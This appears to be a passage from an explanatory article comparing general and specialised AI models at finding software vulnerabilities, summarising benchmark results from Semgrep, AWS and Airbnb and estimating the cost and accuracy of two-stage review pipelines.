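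None of the small models in Fort's tests was fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities. If they work well enough inside a good system, a team has less reason to pay for a large general model or to train a specialised one.

### General models on one kind of flaw

Semgrep's main benchmark covers insecure direct object references, in which an application returns a record without checking that the user is allowed to see it. Anyone can then read someone else's data by changing the number in a web address. The flaw is a missing check rather than a dangerous call, so a model has to work out who should have access.

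Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (June 2026) reported an F1 of 39% for GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), with only a prompt. It reported 32% for Claude Code, which is roughly the average of the two scores in its results table, 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with the later Opus models. Semgrep's own pipeline scored 53% to 61%. Semgrep warned that this was one task, one dataset and one run.

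The warning was justified. Semgrep's August 2026 post on GLM-5.3, a newer model in the same series, gives GLM 5.2 an F1 of only 26.8%, below Claude Opus 4.7. Semgrep listed 11 models, and the table covers five of them, including the best and the worst:

| Model, with only a prompt | Recall | Precision | F1 | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.8% | 74.1% | 65.6% | $0.44 |
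| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.5% | 78.8% | 48.0% | $0.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.4% | 76.3% | 36.9% | $0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.3% | 68.0% | 23.6% | $1.04 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 88.9% | 12.5% | $0.02 |

In August, Claude Opus 5 found four times as many flaws as Opus 4.8. With only a prompt, it also outscored the best result from Semgrep's pipeline in June, when the company concluded that the system around a model mattered more than the model. The August results don't include the pipeline, which may also have improved with the newer model. In *Grounded or Gamed?*, Semgrep's audit of its own benchmark, the pipeline's lead was already small, with a recall of 0.21 against 0.15 for general models.

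General models keep improving, so a specialised detector that beats one may not beat its successor. A team that spent the summer fine-tuning a model to beat Opus 4.8 on this task would have had to start again in August, against a newer model.

### Safe code that looks dangerous

*The state of AI for security*, from Amazon Web Services, introduces the Deception Benchmark, which tests whether general models can recognise code that looks vulnerable but is safe. It has 9,695 scored examples in 16 languages, about half of them safe. The code was written for the benchmark, so no model had seen it in training. In some examples the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a small fix. In others the code is identical, but the surrounding configuration, such as a network rule, blocks the attack in the safe version.

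AWS tested 12 models with a direct question and with a prompt that asks for proof of an exploit. The table covers four of them:

| Model | Prompt | Recall | False positive rate | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 98.5% | 81.0% | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Proof of exploit | 66.4% | 10.1% | 56.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | 99.1% | 92.5% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proof of exploit | 76.9% | 58.6% | 18.3 |
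| Claude Opus 4.8 | Direct | 99.8% | 95.7% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proof of exploit | 83.6% | 32.5% | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Direct | 94.8% | 41.5% | 53.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proof of exploit | 83.2% | 24.9% | 58.3 |

Changing the prompt cut GPT-5.4's false positive rate from 81% to 10%. That change is much larger than the gap between the SuperIntel specialist and any general model, so if every model gets the same prompt, a poor result can be due to the prompt rather than the model. No model kept both its false positive rate and its miss rate below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum standard for production use.

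These rates are worse than a team would see on ordinary code because AWS discarded examples that leading models found easy. That selection also puts any model used for it at a disadvantage. AWS tested no specialised detectors. The closest comparison is with the 8-billion-parameter models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned and tested on pairs of functions from before and after a patch. The recall of those models exceeded their false positive rate by only 5 to 11 percentage points. The pairs came from real projects and left out the surrounding code, so the models are not the only difference between the two tests.

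### Reviewing the pull request that introduced the flaw

The test closest to a reviewer's job comes from Airbnb. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, collected flaws that outside bug reporters, hired testers and Airbnb engineers had found in the company's code. For 40 of these flaws, they identified the pull request that had introduced the flaw and confirmed each match by hand. An agent then reviewed each pull request without knowing that it contained a flaw. The agent could read files, list folders and search file names, but had no tool for reading the project's later history.

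Separately, the agent searched 49 copies of the repository, each taken just before the fix for a known flaw.

| Model | Found when reviewing the pull request (40) | Found when searching the repository (49) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

With so few cases, only the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests is statistically reliable. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each finding matched the known flaw, which may have favoured its own reviews. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not measure precision, and the test had no harmless pull requests.

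The records of each run help explain some of the misses. Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening any files. Most of these were small changes, such as a new parameter or setting, and the Git fix would have looked similar. In another case, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 both read code that let a caller skip a permission check. Sonnet called it an unusual way to write the program, while GPT-5.5 worked out that anyone could use it to perform a privileged operation on another person's behalf. The models were instructed to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm, so they were meant to leave some possible problems unreported.

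GPT-5.5 found about half the flaws in Airbnb's 40 pull requests, and that code is private, which rules out most training-data contamination. In Chen and colleagues' test on public code, an older general model with several prompts found 48%. Nobody has run a fine-tuned detector on the Airbnb pull requests, so there is no direct comparison.

### Agents that prove their findings

The strongest results come from agents that test whether the vulnerabilities they suspect are real. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence published up to November 2026 on AI systems in vulnerability research. Independent firms had confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed, many in code that experts had examined for years. A system built on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, produced reports on a production codebase, and 94.5% of them proved true.

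These figures are precision, and nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed. The SuperIntel specialist also had a precision of about 90%, but about half of the functions in its test were vulnerable, whereas the agents searched real code, where flaws are rare. An agent can run the program to try to trigger a suspected flaw and drop the report if the attempt fails, which a classifier that returns a score can't do. An agent can do this for vulnerability-introducing commits as well as old code, but each attempt takes much longer than scoring a diff.

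Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to partners. OpenAI put security skills into its general GPT-5.6 models instead of releasing a separate security model, according to Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol Against GPT-5.5 for AI Code Security*. On Semgrep's benchmark, the GPT-5.6 models had more than twice the recall of GPT-5.5 but lower precision. The tests by Semgrep, AWS and Airbnb do not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since rated as crossing its critical threshold for cybersecurity.

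### How much skill comes from security data

Dahiya and colleagues do not report results for the untuned model they built their specialist from, so it is unclear how much of the specialist's skill came from security data.

Skill at exploiting vulnerabilities may not carry over to detecting them. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, said that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. On Semgrep's detection benchmark, GLM-5.3 had an F1 of 23.8%, slightly lower than GLM-5.2's 26.8%. Semgrep has not established whether that difference is more than chance, but the test showed no comparable improvement in detection.

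Narrow training may help most when the task is to apply a fixed set of categories. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* describes IBM's CyberPal 2.0 models, which have 4 to 20 billion weights. The largest ranked first and the smallest second at matching vulnerabilities and bug reports to the right weakness category. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned reviewers had a similar advantage over much larger models.

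### Cost, speed and private code

The SuperIntel specialist took 2.3 seconds per function on one graphics processor, compared with 21.9 seconds for Codex 5.3 and 58.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 without reasoning was faster than all three, at 1.2 seconds. Processing one function at a time, the specialist would take about six hours to check 10,000 functions and Opus would take almost a week, although a team can send many requests to a commercial model at once. The specialist is fast mainly because it writes about 218 tokens per answer, whereas Opus writes about 3,300.

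Cost per real flaw found can be misleading when a model finds very few. On Semgrep's benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the lowest cost in the table, at two cents per flaw found, but it missed 93% of the flaws.

Some organisations cannot send source code to an outside company, so they must choose among models they can run themselves. The SuperIntel model fits on a single high-end processor or two slightly smaller ones. GLM 5.2 has about 750 billion weights, which at one byte each would fill at least six of the smaller processors. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about eight months on security benchmarks, according to Lbath and colleagues. SRLabs describes a compromise in which one model plans the review and writes instructions for a local model that reads the code. The same local model found different flaws depending on which model planned the review, so combining two plans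 found more than either one alone.

### A cheap first stage and an expensive second one

A team can also combine the two kinds of model. A small specialised detector scores every change, and a stronger model or a person examines only the highest-scoring ones. A high false positive rate then matters less, as long as the detector doesn't discard real cases.

The next table estimates the effect on 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable. For the specialist, it uses the rates of Ouchebara and Dupont's fine-tuned Llama on PrimeVul (69% recall, 21% false positives), and for the general models, their rates in AWS's test with the proof-of-exploit prompt. The calculation assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently.

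| Arrangement | Vulnerable functions found | False alarms | Precision | Functions the general model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 69 | 2,079 | 3% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 66 | 1,000 | 6% | 10,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 83 | 2,465 | 3% | 10,000 |
| Specialist, then GPT-5.4 | 46 | 210 | 18% | 2,148 |
| Specialist, then Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 518 | 10% | 2,148 |

Using both stages removes most of the false alarms and nearly four-fifths of the expensive model's work. Each stage also misses some real flaws, so the pair finds fewer than either general model alone. The two stages probably share some mistakes, because the specialist forwards code that looks dangerous, and general models struggled with that kind of code in the AWS test. More false alarms would then survive than the table suggests.

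A specialist model's value as a first-stage filter depends on how much money or time each second-stage examination takes. Cyber-JEV's ranking of 7,270 functions put 306 of the 322 vulnerable ones in the top 4,031. Examining only those 4,031 saves 3,239 examinations but misses 16 vulnerable functions. If each examination costs five cents, about what Chen and colleagues paid per commit, this saves $162, or about $10 for each vulnerable function missed. Few teams would accept that trade, and they would do better to run the general model on everything. If a person spends 15 minutes on each function, the same cut saves about 810 hours, or about 50 hours for each one missed, which is much easier to justify. As general models become cheaper, the specialist's best use shifts towards choosing which functions people examine.

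The first stage also limits the whole system, because the second never receives what the specialist discards. On projects missing from its training data, a detector may discard most real cases. A detector that relies on a shortcut, such as scoring long functions higher, would also put a one-line change to a short function, like the Git fix, near the bottom of the list. A team can check for missed cases by examining a random sample of the discarded changes, but the sample has to be large. In the example above, the specialist discards 31 vulnerable functions among 7,852, so a sample of 300 would contain about one.
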